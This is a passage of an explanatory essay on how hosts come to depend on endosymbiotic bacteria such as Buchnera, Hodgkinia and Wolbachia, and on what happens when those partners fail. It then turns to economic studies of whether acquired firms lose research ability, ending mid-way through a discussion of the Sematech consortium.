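Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007) found that a single change in *Buchnera*'s DNA can determine whether an aphid is able to reproduce after exposure to heat (*Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*). They heated pea aphids to about 35 °C for a few hours and measured the activity of *Buchnera*'s genes. In two lines of aphids, the activity of one gene, *ibpA*, rose 25- to 42-fold. In a third line it hardly changed, although this line and one of the others descended from the same female and had been separate for only five years.

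The gene encodes a small heat-shock protein, which in other bacteria binds to proteins unfolded by heat and keeps them from clumping until other proteins can refold them. The gene switches on when part of the cell's gene-reading machinery attaches to two short stretches of DNA in front of it. In most *Buchnera*, 13 letters separate those stretches, including a row of 11 As. The line that did not respond had only ten As. In *E. coli*, changing the same gap by one letter also has a large effect on the response to heat.

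Dunbar's team then compared aphids that descended from a single female but carried *Buchnera* with or without the deletion. The team scanned the two *Buchnera* genomes and found no other difference. On their second day of life, some of the aphids spent four hours at about 35 °C and then returned to 20 °C.

| | *Buchnera* without the deletion | *Buchnera* with the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Aphids that reproduced after heat | Almost all | A minority |
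| *Buchnera* left after heat, compared with unheated aphids | About 30 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Adult weight after heat, compared with unheated aphids | 80 percent | Less than 40 percent |
| Offspring per day at a constant 15 or 20 °C | Fewer | More |

Aphids can encounter such heat in nature when they fall off a plant, because the air just above the soil may be 5 to 25 °C hotter than the air around the leaves.

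The deletion seems to help in cool conditions. At 15 °C, most aphids with the altered *Buchnera* began to reproduce within 48 hours of becoming adults, while most of the others took longer. An earlier experiment had found no difference at 20 °C, but it was small and mixed several lines. The benefit may come from making less of the protein when little of it is needed. Studies of a closely related protein in *E. coli* suggest that large amounts slow growth, perhaps because the protein also sticks to healthy parts of the cell.

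The deletion is also too common in the wild to be simply harmful. It occurred in 13 percent of the samples and in about a fifth of those from some places. If it were simply harmful, selection would keep removing it, and new mutations would have to replace the lost copies. If it reduced reproduction by 10 percent, it would have to arise about once in every hundred aphid generations to stay at a frequency of 10 percent, which Dunbar and colleagues consider implausibly often. They found it in Wisconsin and New York but not in Arizona or Utah, as one would expect if selection acts against it in hot places, though the sample was small.

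Laboratory cultures support the same conclusion. The deletion arose and took over completely or almost completely in two separate cultures kept at a constant 20 °C. A later study, *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance*, reports that the deletion took over cool cultures at a rate of 1.4 per thousand *Buchnera* replications, far more often than expected from the mutation rate alone.

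The deletion is not simply decay, because a line that spends many generations in cool surroundings may do better with it. But after a few hours of heat, nearly all members of that line may fail to reproduce. The aphid's own genes do not protect it, because its fertility depends on how many *Buchnera* survive. The deletion is probably reversible, since the same kind of copying error that removed a letter can add one to a row of ten As. Dunbar and colleagues found a similar row in all six aphid species they compared, and they speculate that it has persisted because it lets lineages adjust to changing temperatures.

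According to the review *Ecological Mercenaries*, *Buchnera*'s sensitivity to heat probably limits where aphids can live, although several facultative bacteria help aphids survive short bursts of heat, possibly by helping *Buchnera* recover. A heat-sensitive endosymbiont also limits carpenter ants.

### What predicts dependence?

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, looked for general patterns in published experiments on 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi, molluscs and worms. Each experiment compared hosts with and without their bacteria. Fisher's team defined a host's dependence as the percentage by which its fitness fell when the bacteria were missing. Depending on the experiment, fitness meant the number of offspring, survival, body size, speed of development or resistance to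 disease.

| Bacteria removed | Average fall in host fitness |
|---|---|
| Passed mainly from parent to offspring | 52 percent |
| Acquired mainly from elsewhere | 21 percent |
| Supplying nutrients | 43 percent |
| Protecting against enemies | 28 percent |
| Supplying nutrients and passed from parent to offspring | 61 percent |
| Supplying nutrients and acquired from elsewhere | 19 percent |

Bacteria that supply nutrients matter more to a host than bacteria that protect it, perhaps because the host needs nutrients in every generation but needs protection only when enemies are present. The figures for protective bacteria are less certain because they depend on whether the experimenters exposed the hosts to a realistic number of enemies.

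There are clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* takes up its bacteria from the sea in every generation but cannot live without them. Aphids very reliably pass on the protective bacterium *Regiella*, yet suffer no appreciable harm without it. Among the 54 partnerships whose age researchers had estimated, hosts in older partnerships were not significantly more dependent, so dependence evidently does not build up at a steady rate.

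Vertically transmitted bacteria, which hosts pass to their offspring, had clearly smaller genomes than the others. Fisher and colleagues also report that, among these bacteria, hosts depended more on those with smaller genomes. That second result is weak because the estimates were very uncertain, with ranges that included zero, and the pattern did not differ significantly from the one among bacteria that hosts acquire from elsewhere.

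These correlations do not show what caused what. Vertical transmission could lead to dependence, since a host lineage that always has the same bacterium can adapt to its presence. The reverse is also possible, since a host that already needs a bacterium gains by passing it on directly instead of leaving its young to find it. A permanently poor diet could also favour both reliable transmission and dependence. Fisher's team accounted for how closely the hosts were related to each other, and likewise the bacteria, so that a dozen similar aphids would not count as a dozen independent cases. This makes the correlation more trustworthy but does not establish which change came first. Researchers could learn more by reconstructing the order of the changes on family trees, or by imposing one mode of transmission on a partnership for many generations.

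The experiments may also understate dependence, because antibiotics do not always reach bacteria inside bacteriocytes. Some of the most dependent hosts are therefore probably missing from the data.

If a host's fitness falls after the bacterium is removed, the host may have lost a real benefit, such as amino acids it could not get elsewhere. Or it may have adapted to the bacterium's presence and now malfunction without it, even if the bacterium never benefited it. Fisher's team included only bacteria with a reported benefit and left out those that manipulate their hosts' reproduction, so their data cannot show whether dependence requires a benefit.

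### Dependence without benefit

Biologists call a partnership an addictive symbiosis when its members need each other even though one or both are no better off than before they met. Some plasmids, small rings of DNA found in bacteria, create such dependence directly by carrying genes for a toxin and for an antidote that breaks down sooner than the toxin. A cell that loses the plasmid soon runs out of antidote, and the remaining toxin harms or kills it.

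Dependence can also arise quickly and by accident. In the biologist Kwang Jeon's laboratory, bacteria infected a culture of *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled organism. The infection was harmful at first, but within years the descendants of the surviving amoebae could not live without it. In *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, Lorch and Jeon (1980) removed the bacteria by growing the amoebae at 26.5 °C, and the amoebae began to die. Reinjecting bacteria early on rescued them, which suggests that the lack of bacteria, and not just the warmth, was killing them. After a longer time without bacteria, the damage became irreversible, though the nuclei of deprived amoebae still worked when the researchers moved them into normal cells.

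The parasitic wasp *Asobara tabida* needs the bacterium *Wolbachia* to reproduce. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* reports that every wasp tested from 13 populations carried *Wolbachia*, and that females could not produce mature eggs after antibiotics removed it. The same treatment did not affect egg production in *Asobara citri*, a close relative without *Wolbachia*, so the antibiotic itself probably did not cause the failure.

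*Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis* (Kremer, Charif and colleagues, 2012) describes a wasp, *Asobara tabida*, that carries three strains of *Wolbachia* but needs only one of them. Without that strain, too many cells in the wasp's ovaries destroy themselves, a process called programmed cell death. Animals use this process both to fight infection and to control how many eggs they make, so *Wolbachia* may have interfered with it to survive in the wasp. If the bacterium suppressed cell death, for example, selection would have favoured wasps that raised it again, and those wasps would have too much cell death once *Wolbachia* was gone. Researchers have not established that this happened.

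*Asobara tabida*'s dependence on *Wolbachia* is probably recent, because no other species in its genus is known to have it. The dependence also varies between populations. Without *Wolbachia*, females from one French population make no eggs, while those from a Canadian population make a few that die early.

An infection can spread this far without helping its host. The two strains that the wasp doesn't need cause cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which infected males have few or no surviving offspring with uninfected females. Uninfected females then leave fewer descendants than infected ones, so the infection becomes more common. The essential strain may have spread with the other two, since all three pass through the same eggs.

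Long infection does not always leave the host dependent on the bacterium. Tu, Lai and Wu (2026, *Curing Parthenogenesis-Inducing (PI) Wolbachia-Induced Reproductive Disorders in the Egg Parasitoid Telenomus remus*) removed *Wolbachia* from another parasitic wasp, in which infected females produce daughters without mating. The cured wasps mated and reproduced normally among themselves. But when cured wasps mated with wasps from a naturally uninfected population, nearly all the offspring were male, which in wasps usually means the eggs were not fertilised. The two populations had become partly unable to interbreed.

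Two partners can also become inseparable in a more general way, without either gaining anything. Lynch and colleagues compare this to what can happen after a gene is duplicated. Suppose the original gene did two jobs, and so do both copies. A mutation can stop one copy from doing the first job without harm, because the other copy still does it. Another mutation can then stop the other copy from doing the second job. The cell now needs both genes to do what one did before. Similarly, a host and a bacterium that can both perform two functions may each lose a different one, and then neither can leave.

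Zachar and Boza treat dependence and benefit as separate questions for similar reasons. They also argue that if independent relatives survive and do better, they should outcompete the dependent pair. A partnership that leaves its members worse off but unable to part is therefore most likely to last where no independent competitors remain, as seems to be the case within *Asobara tabida*. Zachar and Boza also note that some microbes that depend on a partner for food can manage without it when another source supplies the same substance, so this dependence comes from their surroundings and can end when those change.

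### Who gains once neither can leave?

Lynch and colleagues' model begins at this point, with a host and a bacterium that already need each other. Each has a trait that can evolve in either direction. The bacterium's trait, *x*, is positive if it provides for the host and negative if it exploits the host. The host's trait, *h*, is positive if the host takes more from the bacterium and negative if it gives more. Their fitnesses are

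host: *e*^(α*x* + δ*h*)

bacterium: *e*^(−β*x* − γ*h*)

The four Greek letters measure how strongly each trait affects each partner. When both traits are zero, both fitnesses equal 1, the baseline for judging whether either partner has gained.

In the model, the effect of the host's trait on the bacterium (γ) does not change the outcome, because competing bacteria share the same host. Their competition therefore cannot favour more helpful hosts, although selection among hosts can favour more helpful bacteria.

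The direction in which the bacterium evolves depends on which level of selection is stronger relative to drift. Among hosts, that strength is the number of hosts, *N*, multiplied by α. Among bacteria it is β multiplied by *K* + 2*Nm*, the effective population size given earlier for bacteria that can move between hosts. The bacterium evolves to provide for the host if

*N*α > β(*K* + 2*Nm*)

and to exploit it if the inequality goes the other way. The number of hosts needed can be worked out from this for a few cases.

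| Bacteria per host (*K*) | Selection on bacteria relative to hosts (β/α) | Chance of transfer (*m*) | Hosts needed for a helpful bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | more than 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | more than 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | more than 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 | more than 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | no number is enough |

With strict vertical transmission (*m* = 0), a large enough host population always favours helpful bacteria. Transfer between hosts changes this because adding hosts also adds competitors for the bacteria. In the last row, each extra host strengthens selection among bacteria as much as selection among hosts, so a larger population does not change which is stronger.

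If selection is strong, the outcome can switch abruptly near the threshold. If selection is weak, the trait may drift back and forth as the host population grows and shrinks. Bennett and Moran point out that when a host species splits in two, each new species starts with a smaller population. In Lynch's model, such a split could push a partnership below the threshold.

*Buchnera* should be well above it, because its effective population within a host is small and it rarely if ever moves between aphids. Even if selection acted a thousand times as strongly on the bacteria as on the aphids, an effective population of 15 bacteria per host would require only about 15,000 aphids. The genome fits this prediction. Bennett and Moran report that *Buchnera* keeps extra copies of genes for making some essential amino acids on plasmids, which seems to be an adaptation for feeding the aphid.

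Host and bacterium also show signs of conflict. Aphids and grain weevils seem to restrain their bacteria with small proteins resembling those that insects use against infections. Endosymbionts still have many of the genes for their own replication, so a mutation in one could make a bacterium multiply at its host's expense. In mitochondria, most such genes have moved to the nucleus or been replaced by the host's own. Bennett and Moran think this may be the main reason mitochondria escaped the "rabbit hole", in which a host depends on a symbiont that keeps deteriorating.

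Lynch and colleagues also let both partners' traits evolve together. The host always evolved to take more from the bacterium, at least to some degree. Where bacteria could move between hosts, they also evolved to take more from the host, and the two changes often cancelled out. Suppose α and δ are both 0.001, the bacterium's trait falls to −50 and the host's rises to +50. The host's fitness is *e*^0, or 1, the same as at the start, even though both organisms have changed a great deal. If the host had not responded, its fitness would have fallen by about 5 percent.

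Other conditions can favour exploitation. If a bacterium makes its host's cells larger, more bacteria may fit inside, which weakens genetic drift among them. In one set of simulations, letting the number of bacteria per host vary sixfold changed the bacterium's trait by up to a factor of two. High mutation rates can also favour exploitation. When several mutations spread at once in genomes that do not recombine, they interfere with each other's spread, and the bacterium then needs a larger host population to evolve to be helpful.

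The results depend on strong simplifications. The model assumes that every host contains a constant number of bacteria, all of one type, and that neither partner has sex. The environment is stable, and the rate of transfer between hosts cannot evolve, although hosts would often benefit from reducing it. Most importantly, whatever helps one partner harms the other in direct proportion. A mutation that let the bacterium make tryptophan with fewer resources could benefit both, but the model excludes such mutations. It therefore shows how conflicts are likely to turn out, but probably makes partnerships look more antagonistic than they are.

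Lynch and colleagues find that a host is no better off than when it first became unable to leave, before the traits in the model evolved. They accept that some partnerships, including those of many sap-feeding insects, may have begun by making a new way of life possible. An aphid may have gained nothing from its later coevolution with *Buchnera* and still live on a diet its ancestors could not have survived on.

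## What happens when the resident bacterium fails?

A host lineage can sometimes survive the failure of its endosymbiont by taking on another partner. The endosymbiont can't do the same, and it disappears from that host lineage if another microbe replaces it. Allen and colleagues list three recorded outcomes for a badly degraded endosymbiont: a second microbe may make up for what it has lost, another microbe may replace it, or it may persist in a state close to that of an organelle, a working part of the host's cell such as a mitochondrion.

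### A second bacterium fills the gaps

Sharpshooters, a group of leafhoppers, depend on two bacteria. *Sulcia* has lived in the insects and their ancestors for about 250 million years, and its genome has shrunk to 245,000 base pairs. *Baumannia* arrived 25 to 40 million years ago and still has about 686,000 base pairs. Allen and colleagues report that both have lost so many metabolic genes that neither could support the insect alone.

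*Sulcia* had another partner in these insects before *Baumannia*. Many other leafhoppers carry *Nasuia*, which makes histidine and methionine, the two essential amino acids that *Sulcia* cannot make. The review *Unity Makes Strength* reports that *Baumannia* replaced *Nasuia* in sharpshooters, while *Sulcia*, the older bacterium, remained.

Adelgids, relatives of aphids that live on conifers, seem to have replaced both of their bacterial partners repeatedly. *Transitional genomes and nutritional role reversals identified for dual symbionts of adelgids* (Dial, Weglarz and colleagues, 2021) compared bacterial genomes from all five major adelgid lineages. Each lineage has its own pair of bacteria, which make nutrients together. The genomes range from 340,000 to just over 2 million base pairs, and between 34.2 and 87.5 percent of their DNA encodes genes, so the bacteria are apparently at very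 different stages of genome decay.

Dial and colleagues think diet explains the turnover. Adelgids spend half their life cycle in galls on spruce, where they feed on nutrient-rich cells, and the other half on another conifer, where most species drink poorer sap. As lineages gained or lost parts of this cycle, their need for bacterial nutrients would have changed. A bacterium could lose genes while food was rich and then fail its host when food became poor again. The genomes fit this explanation but do not show that the diet changed first.

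### One bacterium becomes several

Cicadas drink xylem sap, the watery liquid that rises from a plant's roots. Many carry *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, a bacterium that makes histidine, methionine and two vitamins. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages that live in the same insect, each with only some of the original genes.

Suppose one *Hodgkinia* cell loses a gene for making histidine. Its descendants can survive as long as other *Hodgkinia* cells in the cicada still make enough histidine. If those other cells then lose a gene for making methionine, the cicada needs both lineages to get the two amino acids that one lineage used to provide.

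In *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts*, Spencer, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) sequenced DNA and RNA from 18 cicadas of six species. The number of *Hodgkinia* lineages varied widely, as did each lineage's share of the *Hodgkinia* population.

| *Hodgkinia* lineages | Cicada | Share of the commonest lineage | Share of the rarest lineage |
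|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Tettigades ulnaria* and a *Diceroprocta* species | all | all |
| 2 | *Tettigades undata* | about 60 percent | about 40 percent |
| 4 | *Okanagana oregona* | about 45 percent | about 2 percent |
| 5 | *Tettigades limbata* | about 75 percent | about 2 percent |
| 12 or more | *Magicicada septendecim* | about 9 percent | 1 percent or less |

In the most extreme cases, the split *Hodgkinia* genomes total more than 1.5 million base pairs, over ten times the size of an unsplit genome. Yet together they contain only the genes that the single ancestor had.

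Splitting also makes some genes scarce. In *Okanagana oregona*, a gene that survives only in the rarest lineage is present in about 2 percent of the *Hodgkinia* cells. Spencer's team found that those cells do not compensate by making more RNA from it. In every species with split *Hodgkinia*, scarcer genes tended to produce less RNA (rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.58). Cells might still compensate when they turn RNA into protein, which the team did not measure. Since no lineage has a full set of genes, the lineages must also exchange proteins or other products, but nobody knows how.

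The cicada then has to get every lineage into every egg. If a lineage makes up a share *p* of the bacteria and *n* of them enter an egg at random, the chance that the egg receives none of that lineage is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

In some *Tettigades limbata* samples, the rarest lineage made up 0.25 percent of the total. If 500 cells entered each egg, about 29 percent of eggs would lack that lineage, compared with about four in a million if 5,000 cells entered.

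Cicadas with many *Hodgkinia* lineages pass on more *Hodgkinia* cells. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* reports an average of 4,889 *Hodgkinia* cells per egg in *Tettigades ulnaria*, which has one lineage, and 30,154 in *Magicicada septendecim*, which has many. The number of *Sulcia* cells did not rise in the same way. In two *Tettigades* species with five and six *Hodgkinia* lineages, every egg tested contained all of them. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* found about 9.5 and 13.2 *Hodgkinia* cells for each *Sulcia* cell in the eggs of two other species, which suggests that *Hodgkinia* may have split in those species too.

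Carrying so many extra bacteria probably burdens the mother. It may also weaken selection among her offspring, because they are more alike when each starts with more bacteria. I can't find evidence of a benefit that would offset these harms. The largest sets of lineages differ greatly in genome size and gene content, whereas one might expect different cicadas to arrive at similar arrangements if splitting were an adaptation. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the harms make *Hodgkinia* more likely to die out and be replaced by another microbe.

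### Fungi in place of bacteria

In many Japanese cicadas, yeast-like fungi have replaced the resident bacterium *Hodgkinia*. Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas*, examined 219 insects from 24 species. All 24 species had *Sulcia*, another resident bacterium, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had the fungi, which were also present in the insects' developing eggs. No individual had both *Hodgkinia* and the fungus.

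The fungi belong to *Ophiocordyceps*, a group that includes cicada-killing parasites. Matsuura and colleagues suggest how a parasite could have become a partner. Young cicadas spend years in the soil, where they often encounter these fungi. Before killing an insect, the fungus multiplies inside it as yeast-like cells. A less harmful mutant might remain in that form and supply nutrients without killing its host. The mutant would also need a way into the eggs, which may be the hardest step.

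One of these fungi could do what *Hodgkinia* does. The fungus of the cicada *Meimuna opalifera* has about 7,000 protein-coding genes, including all those needed to make histidine, methionine and the other amino acids. It also still grows in the laboratory, unlike the fungi tested from five other cicada species, so it may have joined its host more recently.

Matsuura's team estimated that fungi had replaced *Hodgkinia* at least three times, and that one fungus had replaced another at least three times. *Unity Makes Strength* reports that *Hodgkinia* had itself replaced an older bacterium, *Zinderia*. Cicada lineages have therefore survived several changes of partner, but the replaced microbes have disappeared from those lineages.

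The same thing has happened in other insects. Michalik and colleagues found *Vidania*, usually together with *Sulcia*, in 87 of 149 planthopper species. All the species that lacked both bacteria had fungi from the wider group that includes *Ophiocordyceps*. Yeasts have also replaced *Buchnera* in some aphids.

The *Hodgkinia* that the fungi replaced may have decayed until the host needed something better, but those bacteria no longer exist, so nobody can check what condition they were in. Among the Japanese cicadas that still have *Hodgkinia*, all six species with sequenced genomes showed signs of *Hodgkinia* splitting, which fits the decay explanation.

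### Surviving close to an organelle

*Carsonella* has lived in psyllids for 100 to 250 million years, although its genome is badly reduced. Allen and colleagues suggested that it might still function because many of its genes had moved to the insect's genome and the insect sent their products back, much as cells do for mitochondria. Dial and colleagues note that psyllids usually carry at least one other bacterium, so an endosymbiont can be close to an organelle and still have a bacterial partner.

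The *Vidania* with the smallest genomes, at just over 50,000 base pairs, are also close to this state. In the planthopper *Malenia bosnica*, Michalik and colleagues saw unusually many mitochondria in the cells that house *Vidania*. They found no other bacterium nearby that was an obvious source of the proteins *Vidania* can no longer make. Some of these host cells showed signs of degenerating, so it is uncertain whether this arrangement will last.

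### Replacing *Buchnera* in the laboratory

In 2015 Nancy Moran and Yueli Yun replaced the *Buchnera* of one line of pea aphids with *Buchnera* from another. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Always and Forever*, researchers in Japan had found that some of a mother's *Buchnera* float freely outside her cells before they enter a developing embryo, and Moran saw this as a brief opportunity to remove those bacteria and supply others.

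Moran and Yun took aphids whose *Buchnera* had the deletion that makes it sensitive to heat. They kept the aphids at 35 °C for four hours to kill most of the bacteria, then injected *Buchnera* from a heat-tolerant line. The introduced bacteria replaced the original ones and passed to later generations, and the aphids became much more tolerant of heat. So an aphid line can escape a fault in its *Buchnera* if it receives a better strain, though in nature this would rarely if ever happen.

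An unrelated bacterium can also substitute for *Buchnera*. *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* reports that pea aphids that had lost all their *Buchnera* survived and reproduced when they carried a facultative bacterium, which moved into the cells where *Buchnera* normally lives. But in aphids that still had *Buchnera*, the same bacterium suppressed it and reduced the aphids' growth and reproduction.

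### A newcomer that gave no net benefit

In *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful new endosymbiont can eliminate an old one. Biologists often assume that such replacements happen because the newcomer serves the host better.

The researchers worked with the saw-toothed grain beetle, a pest of stored food. Its ancient endosymbiont, *Shikimatogenerans*, makes a compound that the beetle turns into tyrosine, an amino acid it needs to build and darken its outer covering. They injected about 6,000 cells of *Sodalis praecaptivus*, a bacterium that grows in the laboratory, into each of about 350 females. A similar number of control females received salt solution. The *Sodalis* carried a gene for a fluorescent protein, so infected beetles glowed under a microscope.

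Within a week, the *Sodalis* population had grown to roughly ten million cells per beetle, judging by the number of gene copies. The bacteria entered the ovaries and passed from mothers to offspring with 93.75 percent efficiency. But more than half of the infected beetles were dead by day 50, and almost none survived to day 80, when 80 percent of the controls were still alive. The infected beetles also produced fewer larvae, and their offspring had paler coverings, which suggests a shortage of tyrosine.

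*Shikimatogenerans* disappeared quickly from the infected beetles. The team could not find it in 2 of 12 from the first generation of offspring, or in any of the six examined from the third. All ten control beetles examined from the third and later generations still had it.

Competition for nutrients may explain the loss, because *Sodalis* invaded the organs where the beetle supplies *Shikimatogenerans* with almost everything it needs. The beetle's immune response may have caused further damage. *Shikimatogenerans* hardly changed its gene activity after the invasion, probably because it has lost most of its means of regulating its genes. The experiment does not show which cause mattered most.

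Krüsemer and colleagues say that to replace an endosymbiont successfully, a new bacterium must establish itself, pass reliably to the host's offspring, eliminate the old endosymbiont and provide a net benefit. *Sodalis* met the first three conditions. The researchers think it could become less harmful, since it depends on its host's reproduction, and they cite work in which a single mutation turned *E. coli* into a useful partner for stinkbugs. But they used all the remaining infected beetles for microscopy, so nobody knows whether the line would have lasted long enough for *Sodalis* to become less harmful.

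The beetle may also tolerate losing its bacterium unusually well. It can live without *Shikimatogenerans* in the laboratory, where it is safe from predators and from drying out. An aphid that lost *Buchnera* to a harmful newcomer might leave no descendants. The same *Sodalis* strain also does not establish itself in every insect. It failed to coexist stably with the native bacterium of a grain weevil, and fruit flies did not pass it to their offspring.

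### Long partnerships and missing failures

Many ancient partnerships show no sign of such trouble. In *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex*, Michalik, Majewska and colleagues (2026) examined 147 leafhoppers from Poland, Sweden and Austria that looked like a single species, *Verdanus abdominalis*. The insects' DNA fell into seven groups, all of which carried both *Sulcia* and *Nasuia*. In the seven insects whose bacterial genomes the team sequenced, the two bacteria together could make all ten essential amino acids.

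This is good evidence that the partnership has stayed intact while these leafhoppers diverged. It is weaker evidence of how often such partnerships fail, because the seven groups are close relatives and every insect sampled came from a surviving lineage. If an eighth group had lost *Nasuia* and died out, it could not have been sampled.

Researchers can detect a past replacement if the host lineage is still alive, because the microbes' family tree no longer matches the hosts'. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas* found that *Sulcia*'s tree generally matches that of the cicadas, while the fungi's tree mostly does not. This method misses any partner that came and went without leaving descendants, which is one reason Matsuura's counts are minimum estimates. It also misses every case in which the host lineage died out with its bacterium, since bacteria inside insects leave little trace in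 fossils.

Surveys of living insects miss the hosts that died out with their bacteria, so they could make failure look far less dangerous than it was. If 100 partnerships broke down, and 30 host lineages found new partners while 70 died out, a survey could find at most the 30 recoveries. Allen and colleagues observed in 2009 that widespread extinction of endosymbionts had not been seen, and that evidence of replacement came from only a few aphids, weevils and lice. Biologists have since found many more replacements by sampling more insects, but the true failure rate is unknown because sampling living insects cannot reveal how many hosts died out.

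## Do organisations lose abilities when they are absorbed?

Companies often do less new research after a larger company buys them. Biologists cannot observe the insect lineages that died out with their bacteria, but economists have used records of mergers that nearly happened to estimate what acquired firms would have done if they had stayed independent. It is harder to tell whether the acquired firms lost the ability to do the research, or only the money or incentive.

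An organisation keeps some of its abilities in documents, software and equipment. Others exist only as tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on through practice and that documents do not capture. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain exactly. Some laboratory techniques are similar. If the people who know them leave before training anyone else, the organisation has to relearn them by trial and error.

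### Completed and failed mergers

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, studied what happens to research when a firm becomes part of a conglomerate, a company with several different businesses. Seru compared firms that were bought in friendly mergers with firms whose friendly mergers fell through, using news reports to keep only the mergers that seemed to have failed for reasons unrelated to the firm's research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Comparing acquired firms with independent ones in general could mislead, because a buyer may choose a firm that has just had its one big idea and whose research would probably have declined anyway.

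Seru measured the amount of research by the number of patents it produced, and its novelty by how often later patent applications cited those patents. Seru then took the change in the acquired firms after the merger and subtracted the change in the firms that stayed independent. By this measure, the novelty of the acquired firms' research fell by about 60 percent. The fall occurred only in mergers that combined different lines of business, and it was larger when the buyer's headquarters already moved money actively between divisions.

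Seru's explanation is that researchers know more about a novel project than headquarters does, and may exaggerate its prospects if their budget is at risk. Managers who expect this become reluctant to start such projects.

The data on individual inventors fit this explanation. Many inventors left after the mergers, but inventors left at a similar rate from firms whose mergers had fallen through. Most of the decline came from inventors who stayed, and the average inventor's impact fell by more than half. The inventors who stayed presumably still had their skills, at least for a while, so the result is good evidence of lost output but weaker evidence of lost ability. Some of the novel research may also have moved to alliances and joint ventures. The conglomerates formed more of these after buying a firm, and about 40 percent of the effect came from cases where they did.

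Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, especially for software firms such as AI developers. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) examined 1,200 acquisitions by major technology companies and found that most of the acquired startups had no patents. Where innovation could be measured, it usually rose before an acquisition and stayed high only if more acquisitions followed. This suggests that the buyers were responding to existing trends, which is the problem Seru's comparison group helps to avoid.

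### The buyer may gain what the acquired firm loses

Koh, Wang and You (2020), in *The Bright Side of Diversification*, repeated Seru's design but also studied the buyers. They compared the three years before each merger with the three years after. Firms whose mergers failed gained about four more patents a year than firms that were acquired, which is consistent with Seru's results. But buyers that completed a merger gained nearly 18 more patents a year than buyers that withdrew. They report that the buyers' improvement remained when they excluded patents from the newly acquired divisions.

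They call Seru's conclusion about conglomerates "premature". They think acquired firms do worse mainly because layoffs, relocation and worries about jobs disrupt their work, while the buyer benefits from new knowledge. Other work also suggests that central control has advantages. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) cite earlier studies in which companies with centralised research explored more broadly and produced more patents per dollar than those with decentralised research.

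The buyer's gain may matter more than the acquired firm's loss for innovation overall, but the firm's own decline is the better guide to whether it could work alone again. Three years is too short to show whether that decline is temporary or lasting.

### Leaving, staying and fitting in

Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation*, used European patents to reconstruct the careers of pharmaceutical inventors between 1978 and 2015. They then compared inventors at acquired firms with similar inventors at firms that had not been acquired.

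| After an acquisition | Difference from similar inventors |
|---|---|
| Chance of no longer patenting | 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points higher |
| Chance of moving to another employer | 12.2 to 18.9 percentage points higher |
| Output of inventors who stopped | about 2 patents lost, over 30 percent of what they would have produced |
| Output of inventors who moved | about 2 fewer patents, a 30 percent fall |
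| Output of inventors who stayed | nearly 1 fewer patent |

The most productive scientists are normally less likely than others to stop patenting, but ProMarket's *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (2026) reports that this difference largely disappeared during an acquisition. The buyers therefore do not seem to have kept the best researchers and let the others go.

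The inventors who moved kept their own skills but produced less, as one would expect if part of their ability had depended on the colleagues, equipment and methods they left behind. Ornaghi and Cassi, unlike Seru, found that acquisitions made inventors more likely to leave. Different comparison groups may explain the disagreement, because all of Seru's firms had been through at least an attempted merger, which can unsettle staff even if it fails.

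Inventors who stayed and worked with the buyer's staff lost very little output. Similarly, *Inventor Commingling and Innovation in Technology Startup Mergers & Acquisitions* (Chen, Hsu and Zvilichovsky, 2020) found that patents and citations increased after mergers in which the two firms' inventors worked together more. In biotechnology, Verginer and colleagues (2022) found that inventors tended to stay more productive if their expertise matched the buyer's existing research.

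But close cooperation may also make the two firms harder to separate. *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* compared the wording of patents by the same lead inventors before and after their firms were acquired. Their patents became 28.9 to 46.8 percent more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors, with no such change when a merger was announced but not completed. An inventor whose work fits the buyer's so closely may be very productive inside the merged company but less useful outside it. Counting patents would measure only the productivity.

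### Sematech

Organisations can also pool research without merging. In 1987, when Japanese companies were taking a growing share of the computer chip market, 14 US chip makers formed a research consortium called Sematech. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the government paid just under half. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also supplied about 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Texas for 6 to 30 months. Members continued to do their own research and could leave with two years' notice. Three had left by early 1993.

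Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used data on 71 US chip firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's 14 members, to examine how membership affected a firm's total research spending, including its payments to Sematech. Members' spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after Sematech began, while other firms' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After accounting for each firm's age, its usual and recent spending, and industry-wide changes, they estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. A reduction of 1.4 percent of sales would amount to about $300 million a year.

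Irwin and Klenow think the members saved money by sharing research that each would otherwise have done separately. In their model, a firm's effective research is

own research + (1 + λ) × θ × members' total contributions

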